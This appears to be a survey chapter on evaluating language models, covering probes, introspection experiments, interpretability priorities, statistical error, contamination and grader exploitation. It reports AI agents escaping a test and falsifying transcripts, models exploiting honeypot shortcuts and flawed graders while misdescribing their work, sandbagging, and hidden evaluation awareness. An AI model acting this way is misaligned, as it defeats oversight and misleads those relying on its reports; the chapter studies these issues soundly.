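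Another control concerns models that write their own conclusions instead of judging someone else's. Earlier researchers found that probes could predict whether these answers were correct, and took this as a sign of hidden knowledge. Villuri and colleagues instead predicted correctness from ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and whether it was complete. With careful labels, the visible features reached an AUROC of at least 0.95 for the 4-billion-parameter model, while the probe reached 0.84 at best. The models often failed by writing fragments, which can be seen without looking inside the network.

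A probe that predicts the correct answer when a model gives a wrong one doesn't necessarily show that the model had the right answer and then lost it. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) trained a probe to predict which option a model would choose. On 155 wrong answers, the probe picked the correct option 70% of the time and the model's actual choice only 17% of the time. But when the model gave two different answers to the same question, the probe matched the option chosen in each answer only 54% of the time, which is no better than chance. The probe was probably predicting the answer the model usually gives to that question. If the model usually gets a question right, such a probe would pick the correct option even when the model gets it wrong.

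Villuri and colleagues did not steer the activations, so they haven't shown that the model uses the information their probe reads. Their tasks were artificial, and none of the models had more than 8 billion parameters. The result is a reason to compare every probe with the model's output scores and the visible text, but it doesn't show that larger models never have information that is missing from their outputs.

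### Predicting success before the answer

Researchers can also train a probe to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, using the model's activations after it reads the question but before it produces a token. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) trained such probes on trivia questions for models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted success on other sets of factual questions, better than the models' stated confidence did. They did worse on grade-school mathematics, with an AUROC of roughly 0.6 to 0.7.

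Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, got better results on mathematics by training probes directly on each model's successes and failures. They ran every model several times on each question, recorded which questions it got right, and trained probes at different layers and at several positions just after the question. They chose the best combination on one set of questions and tested it on another. For one small mathematics model, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.84. A classifier that used only the words of the question reached 0.64, so most of the probe's advantage over guessing came from something other than vocabulary. For a small general-purpose model, however, question length predicted success slightly better than the probe did (0.73 against 0.68).

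The prediction became worse when a model reasoned for longer. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, has three reasoning settings:

| Reasoning setting | Accuracy | AUROC of the probe | AUROC from the question's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 |

Some of this decline may be noise. The AUROCs are averages over three test sets, and one of them, AIME 2025, has only 30 questions. At the highest setting the model got 28 of those right, so that part of the average depends on where the probe ranked two failures. But the same trend appeared in a separate test on 2,975 competition questions, where the correlation between the probe's prediction and the model's success rate fell from 0.58 at the low setting to 0.40 at the high one. A more flexible probe recovered much of the lost accuracy in the first test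 but did far worse in the second.

A decline makes sense if much of what decides success happens during the reasoning. For example, activations recorded before the model starts reasoning can't show a mistake that it makes early on and later corrects. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not probe during the reasoning, so it is unknown how much better the predictions would become as the solution progressed.

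They also compared difficulty for models with difficulty for people. The competition questions had difficulty ratings based on secondary-school students' results. Probes predicted those ratings from the activations with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate. As GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, the two kinds of difficulty diverged. It wrote more on questions that students find hard, even when it was likely to get them right. This is a reason for caution about any method that uses human difficulty to estimate a model's ability, including METR's time horizons, because human difficulty may predict a model's failures less well as the model gets stronger.

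Although the probes make errors, the researchers used them to send each question to the model with the best balance of predicted success and cost. This matched the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B's highest setting on one mathematics benchmark at about 70% lower cost. The researchers did not test whether a probe trained on mathematics also works on programming.

### Reading what a request requires

An agent has to work out what a request requires before it can choose a tool. In *Structured but Silent* (October 2026), Choo, Song and colleagues tested whether a model's activations contain that information. They classified requests by three yes-or-no questions: whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or comparison, and whether it changes anything in the world. The answers are all no for a request to name the element with the symbol Fe, and all yes for a request to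 find this month's highest utility bill and pay it.

The researchers trained probes on 1,600 requests and tested them on 920 others, using four open-weight models with 7 billion to 9 billion parameters. The probes answered all three questions correctly for 92.5% to 94.8% of the test requests. When given the definitions and four examples and asked to classify the same requests in words, the models answered all three correctly for 54% to 69%.

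That gap is not a fair measure of hidden knowledge. The probes had 1,600 labelled examples and the models had four, so some of the gap may come from the probes learning how the researchers assign labels. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts might narrow it. They also compared the probes with the models' written answers rather than the underlying scores, so a misplaced threshold, as in the logic experiment, could explain part of the gap.

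Much of the information was also in the wording of the requests. Classifiers that used only the text, not the four models' activations, got all three questions right for 83% to 86% of the requests. The researchers therefore wrote 220 misleading requests. One described a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 cables and asked how many cables it lists. The title suggests looking up live data, but the answer is in the request. On this set, the probes' accuracy fell to between 58% and 62%, compared with 36% to 39% for the text classifiers. The probes evidently detected more than the most obvious cues, but they were far less reliable than the main result suggests.

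Nobody has yet shown that the models use this information when they choose a tool. A researcher could test this by steering the activations towards "needs outside information" and checking whether an agent starts searching the web for things it already has. Without that test, a probe accuracy of 94% does not show that the agent will pick the right tool.

### What a model reports about itself

Asking a model about its internal activity would be simpler than training a probe. Researchers call accurate reports of this kind introspection, and they disagree about whether language models can introspect.

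Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection. The first is privileged access, which means the model's report must depend on internal information that one couldn't get from the prompt. The second is that the model must represent something about its own internal states, not just use them. A model that classifies a film review as positive uses its activations, but this would not count as introspection.

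Singh and colleagues then re-examined experiments that seemed to show introspection. In one, Ji-An and others had sorted sentences about everyday actions into two groups according to a model's activations. The model could learn from examples to predict which group a new sentence belonged to. Singh and colleagues found that a classifier could do this at least as well using the representations of the words before any layer had processed them. When they sorted the sentences along an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always naming the larger group. So the original result didn't require privileged access.

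Steering experiments provide the stronger evidence. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers added the representation of a concept to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected "thought". Because the researchers know what they injected and when, they can check whether the model's report is accurate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the two models detected the injection about 20% of the time and almost never reported one that hadn't happened.

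Later studies got higher rates. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model almost always denied that a concept had been injected, although its activations contained clear signs of the injection. These signs weakened in the final layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The information in the model's guesses about which of nine concepts had been injected also rose, from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would give about 3.2 bits. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites a study by Rivera and Africa that trained models for the task. The trained models detected up to 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of concepts they had not trained on, without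 false alarms.

These experiments meet the condition of privileged access, because the prompt is the same whether or not there is an injection. Singh and colleagues object that a model could succeed by noticing that something is unusual, without detecting that anyone altered its activations. Because the original experiment always paired the unusual with altered activations, they added a third kind of trial, in which they used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with a concept, without altering its activations. Two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, had detected real injections about as well as Claude did, with very few false alarms. Both also reported injections in the new trials. They still couldn't tell injections from manipulation through the prompt when given a separate option for the latter.

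The supporters' best reply is that the concept "bread" has no direct connection with the idea of having been injected. Adding it could make a model talk about bread, but it is harder to see why it would make the model report an intervention. This argument rules out the simplest explanation of the report, that the injection directly pushes the model towards what it says, but the model could still be reacting to unusual activity in general. Such a general sensitivity doesn't easily explain how the model names the right concept, but the injection's push towards that word could. Singh and colleagues couldn't run their test on the Claude models, because people outside Anthropic can't steer them, so their results don't settle what those models were doing.

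Whatever mechanism produces them, self-reports are a poor way to measure capability. Suppose researchers inject a concept in half of all trials, and a model detects 20% of the injections with no false alarms. Its reports of an injection are always right, but when it reports none, there is still a 44% chance that one occurred, only slightly below the initial 50%. A document in the prompt also changed one model's detection rate by a factor of more than 100. An evaluator who wants to use a model's account of how it solved a problem should check it against an intervention or the model's success on varied items, and give little weight to a denial.

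### Why Anthropic stopped trying to explain whole networks

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a network. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to explain networks completely, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how those parts produce behaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) explains why the team now puts most of its effort into work that can improve safety within about 18 months.

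Researchers have found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but the need for partial explanations has become more urgent. Developers want to catch misbehaviour during training and use, and to anticipate how training will affect later models. They also rely on reading a model's written reasoning, which may be becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

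Investigating past incidents is another reason to examine a model's internal activity, because investigations often depend on what the model was processing when it acted. The written record may not be enough. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into another company's systems. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the outside investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts and couldn't query the main model. The investigators found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated.

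Translating activations into text has turned out to be more practical than explaining every mechanism. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one network to describe an activation in words and a second to reconstruct the activation from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must carry much of the activation's information. Researchers don't have to decide beforehand what to look for, as they do with a probe. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model represented a situation as an evaluation without writing this in its output. However, training directly rewards only close reconstructions, not true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Anthropic does not consider such tools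 reliable enough to be its main defence.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) explains that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments, agents and long chains of thought.

Cammarata is more optimistic about complete explanations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that people can now understand most neurons, the individual units of a network, even in models with trillions of parameters. In his view, many researchers misread the evidence when they concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, making them impossible to study directly. He presents this as a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, knowing what each neuron responds to is only a start on explaining how millions of them together solve a problem.

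### Narrow and broad abilities

Researchers have had more success in detecting whether a single conclusion is valid than in measuring reasoning as a whole. One reason is that a probe learns by comparing activations with different labels, such as "valid" and "invalid". A model's general ability to reason is the same whichever question it is processing, so all of one model's activations would get the same label, leaving the probe nothing to compare. Researchers can divide reasoning into narrower pieces and probe each one, but then they need a theory of how the pieces combine, which is the problem Freiesleben wants nomological networks to solve.

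Long tasks are also harder to study this way. For a yes-or-no question, the relevant activity occurs in a few places just before the answer. An agent that spends hours on a programming project produces activations at every layer for each of perhaps a million tokens, and the relevant information in them changes as the work proceeds. Causal tests become harder too, because a researcher can predict how a small change should affect a yes-or-no answer but not how it should affect a project two hundred steps later.

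For narrow abilities, internal evidence can explain why a model gets the same score on different tasks. Qwen3-0.6B scored 50% on both the logic questions and the longer mazes, but a new threshold would fix much of the failure on the logic questions and probably none of the failure on the mazes. Interventions can also test whether a model uses the information that a probe finds. Borsboom's account of validity requires this kind of evidence, but so far researchers have it for parts of tasks rather than for abilities such as reasoning.

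Measuring how often a model succeeds still requires observing its behaviour. A law firm could use a probe to flag contracts that a model is likely to misread, and have a lawyer check those first. But to train that probe, the firm would first have to run the model on many contracts and mark the results.

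## Random error in evaluation results

A model that gets 140 of 200 items right scores 70%, but it might score 66% or 74% on another 200 similar items. Random error is the part of a result that would change, in either direction, if someone repeated the test. It can come from the choice of items, the randomness of the model's answers, the wording of the prompt, the software that runs the test, or the grader, so an evaluator who varies only one of these measures only part of the error.

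### The standard error of a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the basic methods for language models. The standard error is the typical distance between the score on one sample of items and the score on the whole population of similar items. For a score $p$ on $n$ items marked right or wrong, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 70% on 200 items has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 64% to 76%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

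The formula is unreliable on very small benchmarks. If a model gets 20 out of 20, the formula gives a standard error of zero, yet a model with a true success rate of 86% would get the same score about one time in 20. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* argues that such methods usually understate the uncertainty dramatically on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. For a score of 140 out of 200, a more careful method (the Wilson interval) gives nearly the same range as the formula, 63% to 76%.

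Related items are a bigger problem. Suppose the 200 items are five questions on each of 40 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get all five questions about it wrong. If the five answers were always all right or all wrong, the test would provide only 40 independent results, and the standard error would be 7.2 points. Miller's correction measures how strongly results within a group agree and increases the standard error accordingly. It raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages.

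Repeated answers to the same item are related too, so five answers to each of 200 items don't count as 1,000 items. They still reduce random error if the evaluator averages them for each item first. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. Compared with one answer per item, two answers reduce the variance (the standard error squared) by a third and four reduce it by half. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of items.

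Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the randomness, even though this seems to take less computation than repeating each item. In the same example, if the items were true-or-false questions, a model at temperature zero would always get an item right if its chance had been above half, and always get it wrong otherwise. A score based on one answer per item would be just as noisy as before, and repeating the items would no longer reduce the noise.

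### Comparing two models item by item

Suppose model A scores 70% on the 200 items and model B scores 64%. Both models solve 110 items, only A solves 30, only B solves 18, and neither solves 42. A leads by 12 items, or 6 percentage points.

Someone who has only the two scores must combine their standard errors, which gives 4.7 points for the gap. That calculation treats the models as if they had taken different tests, so that A might have had easier items. They took the same test, and the 152 items on which they agree favour neither of them. If $b$ is the number of items only A solves and $c$ the number only B solves, the paired standard error is

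$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{200}\sqrt{48 - 0.72} \approx 0.034$$

or 3.4 points. The 95% interval for A's lead now runs from −0.7 to 12.7 points, compared with −3.2 to 15.2 without pairing. It still includes zero, so the evaluator can't yet conclude that A is better. If the models kept disagreeing at the same rate, a test would need about 515 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap this large. For a 3-point gap, Miller calculates about 970 items in a favourable case where the answers contain no randomness, and he suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000.

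Pairing works especially well when combined with averaging over repeated answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that similar models tend to fail the same items. Pairing removes much of the error from item difficulty, and the remaining error is usually mostly randomness in the answers, which averaging can reduce. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half would need to differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. With pairing, they would need to differ by 8 points, and with both pairing and averaging, by 2 to 4. Anyone can do the paired calculation if developers publish their results for each item, but total scores aren't enough.

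### How much agents vary from run to run

Small random differences early in an agent's run can lead to different results. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open-weight models in two harnesses at two temperature settings. Each combination attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points across combinations. An improvement of 2 or 3 points, which many papers report, could therefore be luck if it is measured from a single run.

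The scores varied about as much at a temperature of zero, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the calculations. In one case, two runs of Qwen3-32B were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

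One of these agents averaged 34.4%, and its single-run scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The usual formula, which also accounts for variation from the choice of tasks, gives a standard error of 2.1 points for one run. Averaging ten runs would reduce that only to about 1.6 points, because the tasks stay the same. More runs are enough to determine which of two agents does better on these particular 500 tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36.

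Companies often want to compare agents on one task of their own, which is harder. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored the result by AUROC on a million flights the agents had not seen. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each under fixed settings. The standard deviation between identical runs was typically 0.0107, which is larger than the 0.0095 difference between the averages of the best and worst pairings. Given the observed differences between agents, comparing three runs of each would put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time, and a reliable ranking would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

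### Success at least once and success every time

An agent's result depends on whether the evaluator requires it to succeed at least once in several attempts or every time. If an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task and its attempts are independent, it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (pass@3) and a 51% chance of succeeding all three times (pass^3). Anthropic gives a similar example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts.

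The 99% figure is evidence of what the agent can produce for someone who checks its work, and the 51% figure is evidence of how dependable it is. The 80% figure is the right one for predicting what share of a large batch of work will succeed on the first attempt.

These calculations work for a single task but not for a benchmark average. Two agents can both average 80% and behave very differently:

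| Agent | One attempt | At least once in three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an 80% chance on every task | 80% | 99% | 51% |
| Always solves 80% of tasks, never the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Real agents fall between having the same chance of success on every task and always solving some tasks while never solving the rest. If the agent that averaged 34.4% had the same chance on every task, it would solve 88% of them at least once in five attempts and 0.5% of them all five times. Bjarnason and colleagues measured 52.9% and 15.5%. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) also warns that attempts often aren't independent, even on a single task. Evaluators therefore can't calculate either figure from the average and have to measure both by repeating each task.

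Repeated runs also show which failures are worth retrying. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, while a Doubao model scored 0.10 in all three. Another attempt might well succeed for the Qwen model but probably not for the Doubao model. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on data analysis, includes newer models. On tasks labelled "stop", GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt at any task it solved at all. On tasks labelled "divert", 11 of the 13 agents did not solve any of them in all three attempts.

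A high at-least-once figure is useful only if someone can pick out the good attempt. In the flight-delay experiment, keeping the best of three attempts raised the typical AUROC by 0.0081, but Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka first had to reject the runs that broke the task's rules on data use. Only ten of the 312 runs broke them, but those ten included the seven with the highest scores, so a team that kept the highest score without checking would have chosen a run that broke the rules.

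### Whether agents are becoming more reliable

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted each of 165 research and file-handling tasks from GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench five times. The researchers also reworded every task in five ways, changed the format of the tools, and made tools fail at random with 20% probability.

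Their overall reliability score combines consistency between runs, robustness to these changes, and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Over the two years, reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA. Most agents still performed well when tools failed, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions.

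The consistency part of the score is easy to misread because an agent that always fails a task scores as high as one that always solves it. If an agent solves a task in a share $p$ of its runs, its consistency on that task is $(2p-1)^2$. Over five runs, five successes give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04, but no successes also give 1. An agent that used to fail a hard task every time and now solves it in three runs out of five has become more useful, yet its consistency on that task has fallen from 1 to 0.04. This may partly explain why smaller models often looked at least as consistent as larger ones. Slow progress on this measure is therefore weak evidence that agents have become no more dependable. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) avoids the problem by sorting tasks into those an agent solves always, sometimes and never, then using a paired test to check whether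 a new setting moves tasks into the "always" group.

### Prompts, software and graders

A prompt that lowers a model's score by 2 points will tend to do so every time the evaluator uses it, so repeating the test with that prompt won't reveal the error. The error still counts as random because another evaluator would have written a different prompt. The same is true of errors from the choice of software and grader.

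In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed the text of benchmark items without changing the right answers. They tried several kinds of change to the words, such as typos and extra spaces, and recorded the most damaging one on each of six multiple-choice benchmarks. On average, these changes lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.5 points and that of GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, by 9.3. The most damaging paraphrases lowered their scores by 0.4 and 5.7 points. A single change of any kind altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. These figures overstate the effect of a typical change, because they record the worst version in each group and the researchers ran each version only once. Typos also lowered scores consistently, so their effect is more like that of a harder test than that of random error.

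Ordinary differences in instructions can matter much less. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested four prompts on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so the software cut off many of the answers. Marking those answers as wrong would have raised the share of the variance due to prompts from about 3% to 70%.

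The computer an agent works on can also change its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* ran the same Claude model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with six different limits on memory and processing power. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra memory and processing power mainly prevented crashes and hardly changed the score. Beyond that, agents could use heavier methods, such as installing large software packages, so the test became easier. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.5 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the set-ups match. The makers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to set resources for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than the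 previous version.

Differences between harnesses add more error. Terminal-Bench 2.0 published intervals that accounted only for variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks. These intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on its leaderboard. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models in six harnesses and also accounted for the choice of tasks and harness. The intervals then overlapped for all 16 pairs.

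The choice of grader affects results most when grading requires judgment. Messing had three language models judge 141 responses from a safety benchmark. Differences involving the judges accounted for 73% of the variance in the average rating, mostly because some judges were stricter than others. Rerunning the same judge with the same prompt would have revealed almost none of this variance.

### What more items can and can't fix

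Leaving out interactions between the sources, Messing's formula for the variance of a score is

$$SE^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompts}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{graders}}}{M}$$

where $N$, $V$ and $M$ are the numbers of items, prompts and graders, and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. Adding items reduces only the first term. Take the score of 70% again, and suppose that scores vary by 2 points between prompts and by 3 points between graders:

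| Items | Prompts | Graders | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 4.8 points |
| 20,000 | 1 | 1 | 3.6 points |
| 200 | 3 | 3 | 3.9 points |

Adding two prompts and two graders reduces the standard error almost as much as adding 19,800 items. For the 20,000 items, the simple formula would give a standard error of 0.3 points, less than a tenth of the real one. Messing found the same problem in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. He replaced the voters with a single language-model judge and a single prompt, and checked how often the usual 95% interval contained the average over all his judges and prompts. It did so about 95% of the time with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000.

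Reporting only the best of several results can also turn random error into bias, an error that pushes results in one direction. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the best of ten runs will be about 2.3 points too high on average. Messing cites evidence that 27 private versions of Llama 4 were tested on Chatbot Arena before its release, and that only the top scorer's result was made public.

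Adding more items to a test doesn't reduce bias. Suppose a model's true success rate is 70%, but the grading software rejects 5% of its correct answers because of their format. The expected score is then 66.5%. With 200 items, the 95% confidence interval would typically run from 60% to 73%, which includes the true rate. With 20,000 items, it would typically narrow to between 65.8% and 67.2% and exclude the true rate. Test answers in the training data or a poor choice of prompts and tools can also bias a score, and a small standard error is not evidence that a score is free of such bias.

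## Systematic errors that raise or lower a model's score

If a model solves a hard mathematics problem in a fair test, it can solve that problem under those conditions. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but the prompt may also have been unclear, the computing budget too small or the answer key wrong. A success is therefore stronger evidence than a failure, provided that the model hadn't seen the answer before, guessed it or earned the mark without doing the task. The first three problems lower a model's score, and the last three raise it.

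### What makes a failure informative

A single failure can come from an unlucky random draw, ambiguous wording or software that misreads the answer, so evaluators should look for consistent failure on similar items. Under the approach in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, they also describe the weakness no more broadly than the failures justify. For example, a model that can find a fact in one paragraph but can't combine evidence from several has a more specific problem than poor reading comprehension.

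Repeating a failed attempt provides only limited evidence that a model can't do a task. Ten failures in ten independent attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, because a model with that rate would fail all ten about one time in 20. The evidence is even weaker if all ten attempts used the same confusing prompt. To claim that a model can't do a task, an evaluator therefore has to vary the prompt, tools and budget, and confirm that a person or a reference solution can pass the same grader, which shows that the task is solvable.

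Elicitation means bringing out a model's best performance. The mildest methods change only the input, for example by adding worked examples or writing the first words of the model's answer. Stronger methods train the model further. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), training on a small number of correct demonstrations is a strong way to recover an ability that a model has but doesn't show. But training can also teach a new ability. If training on 20 worked solutions raises a model's score from 10% to 70%, the model probably had most of the skill already, whereas if it takes 20,000, the training may have supplied the skill.

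Software around a model can also change its score. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models built software to help weaker ones with tasks such as tracking what several people believe. Across 72 runs, the weaker models showed large and reliable improvements. But the strong models had worked out the structure of the task in advance and built it into the software, so the results are better evidence about the combination than about the weaker models. Models that already did well gained less, and the software could make them give wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right.

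### Contamination

Contamination raises a score by letting a model recall answers instead of working them out. Suppose a model can solve 70% of a benchmark's items without having seen the answers, but a fifth of the items leaked into its training data with their answers. If it recalls all the leaked answers, it will score 76% (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 100%).

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways that benchmark items get into a model's training data, a problem called contamination. Developers collect training text from the web, which may include the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its problems. The question-and-answer sets used for later training may contain similar items. Some people also add benchmark items on purpose to raise a model's score. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the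 NLP World* (2026) collects findings from 2024 on ten open-weight models and seven multilingual benchmarks. More than 80% of the model-benchmark pairs that researchers had checked showed contamination, though all ten models are now old.

Developers can search their own training data for benchmark questions. In *IronLLM* (2026), a report on compact language models, the developers looked for five-word sequences from benchmark questions and gave rare sequences more weight. They kept matches above 0.3 for further checks, counted a combined score of 0.8 or more as contamination, and examined borderline cases by hand. Because this search misses paraphrases, they also compared questions by meaning in part of the data, counting a match only if both items meant the same thing and tested the same thing.

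Outside evaluators rarely have access to a model's training data, so they look for signs of contamination in its behaviour. In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), researchers deleted parts of benchmark problems, rewrote them or added noise before passing them to a model. Many models scored higher on the altered problems, by widely varying amounts, although such changes shouldn't consistently make problems easier. The researchers suspect that the remaining fragments trigger recall of the original problems. But rewriting can also make a problem clearer, so a gain after deletion would be stronger evidence of contamination than a gain after rewriting.

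Another clue to contamination is that a benchmark's scores rise after its publication by more than results on other benchmarks would suggest. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes a test for such jumps. Contamination would explain a jump, but so would training on the same type of task without using the actual items.

An item that every model has memorized no longer separates strong models from weak ones. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) therefore argues that most of the useful information in a contaminated benchmark comes from the few items that are still hard and unseen.

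### Guessing and shortcuts

A model that knows nothing will get about 25% on a test with four options per question. The usual correction is

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{S - g}{1 - g}$$

where $S$ is the score and $g$ is the rate for guessing. A score of 70% becomes 60%. The formula assumes that the model either knows the answer or guesses blindly. If it can rule out two of the four options, its guesses succeed half the time and the correction is too small.

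Guessing can also raise scores on open questions if the evaluator allows many tries. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt at a task. One benchmark was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, without its multiple-choice items. When models were told whether each answer was right, they eventually solved roughly twice as many questions as on their first submission, a gain of 25.2 percentage points. Without that feedback, the gain was 9.3 points. Some of the difference will come from models correcting their mistakes and some from lucky guesses. In either case, a user with an open question usually has nobody to say which answer is right.

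Even when models received no feedback on their submissions, the researchers counted a question as solved if any submission was correct. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models often reached a good answer, then replaced it with a worse one.

A shortcut is a clue in a test item that lets a model find the answer without using the ability being tested. For example, the longest option in a multiple-choice test might usually be right. Evaluators can look for shortcuts by removing information that the task requires and checking whether accuracy falls to chance, as Villuri and colleagues did when they hid the premises of their logic questions. Evaluators can also test the model on items from another source.

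A method that doesn't work can still score well if the test items contain a shortcut. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model to print a special symbol when it recognised a test, then checked whether probes could predict the symbol from the model's internal activity. In their items from BIG-Bench Hard, every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. One probe reached 0.931 on these items but 0.44 to 0.49 on three other sets. The shortcut inflated the probe's score, and a shortcut can inflate a language model's score in the same way.

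### Exploiting the grader

Automatic graders check something easier to measure than the task, such as whether a program passes a set of tests. A model can satisfy the check without doing what the instructions require. Evaluators look for this by reading the transcripts of high-scoring runs and building "honeypots", test environments with a forbidden shortcut deliberately included.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured how often two Anthropic models took the shortcut in one honeypot. Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 57% of runs and Claude Fable 5.2 in 34%. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rates were 53% and 7%. On a separate programming task with a flawed grader, which nobody had designed as a trap, Fable 5.2 still exploited the flaw. A low rate in an obvious honeypot is therefore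 weak evidence that a model's other scores are honest. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

At first, peralice thought the grader had wrongly flagged some of Fable 5.2's runs, because the model's description of its solutions sounded legitimate. But the numbers in the description differed from those in the code. The best safeguard is therefore to check the work itself, as the researchers did in the flight-delay experiment.

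### Poor prompts and missing tools

A prompt can lower a score by leaving the task unclear or by giving instructions that suited an older model. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* includes advice on instructions written for earlier models, choosing an effort level, and handling cases where the model stops before the work is done. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's warning that older prompts are often too prescriptive for Fable. An evaluator who uses the same prompt for every generation to keep the comparison fair may therefore put the newest model at a disadvantage.

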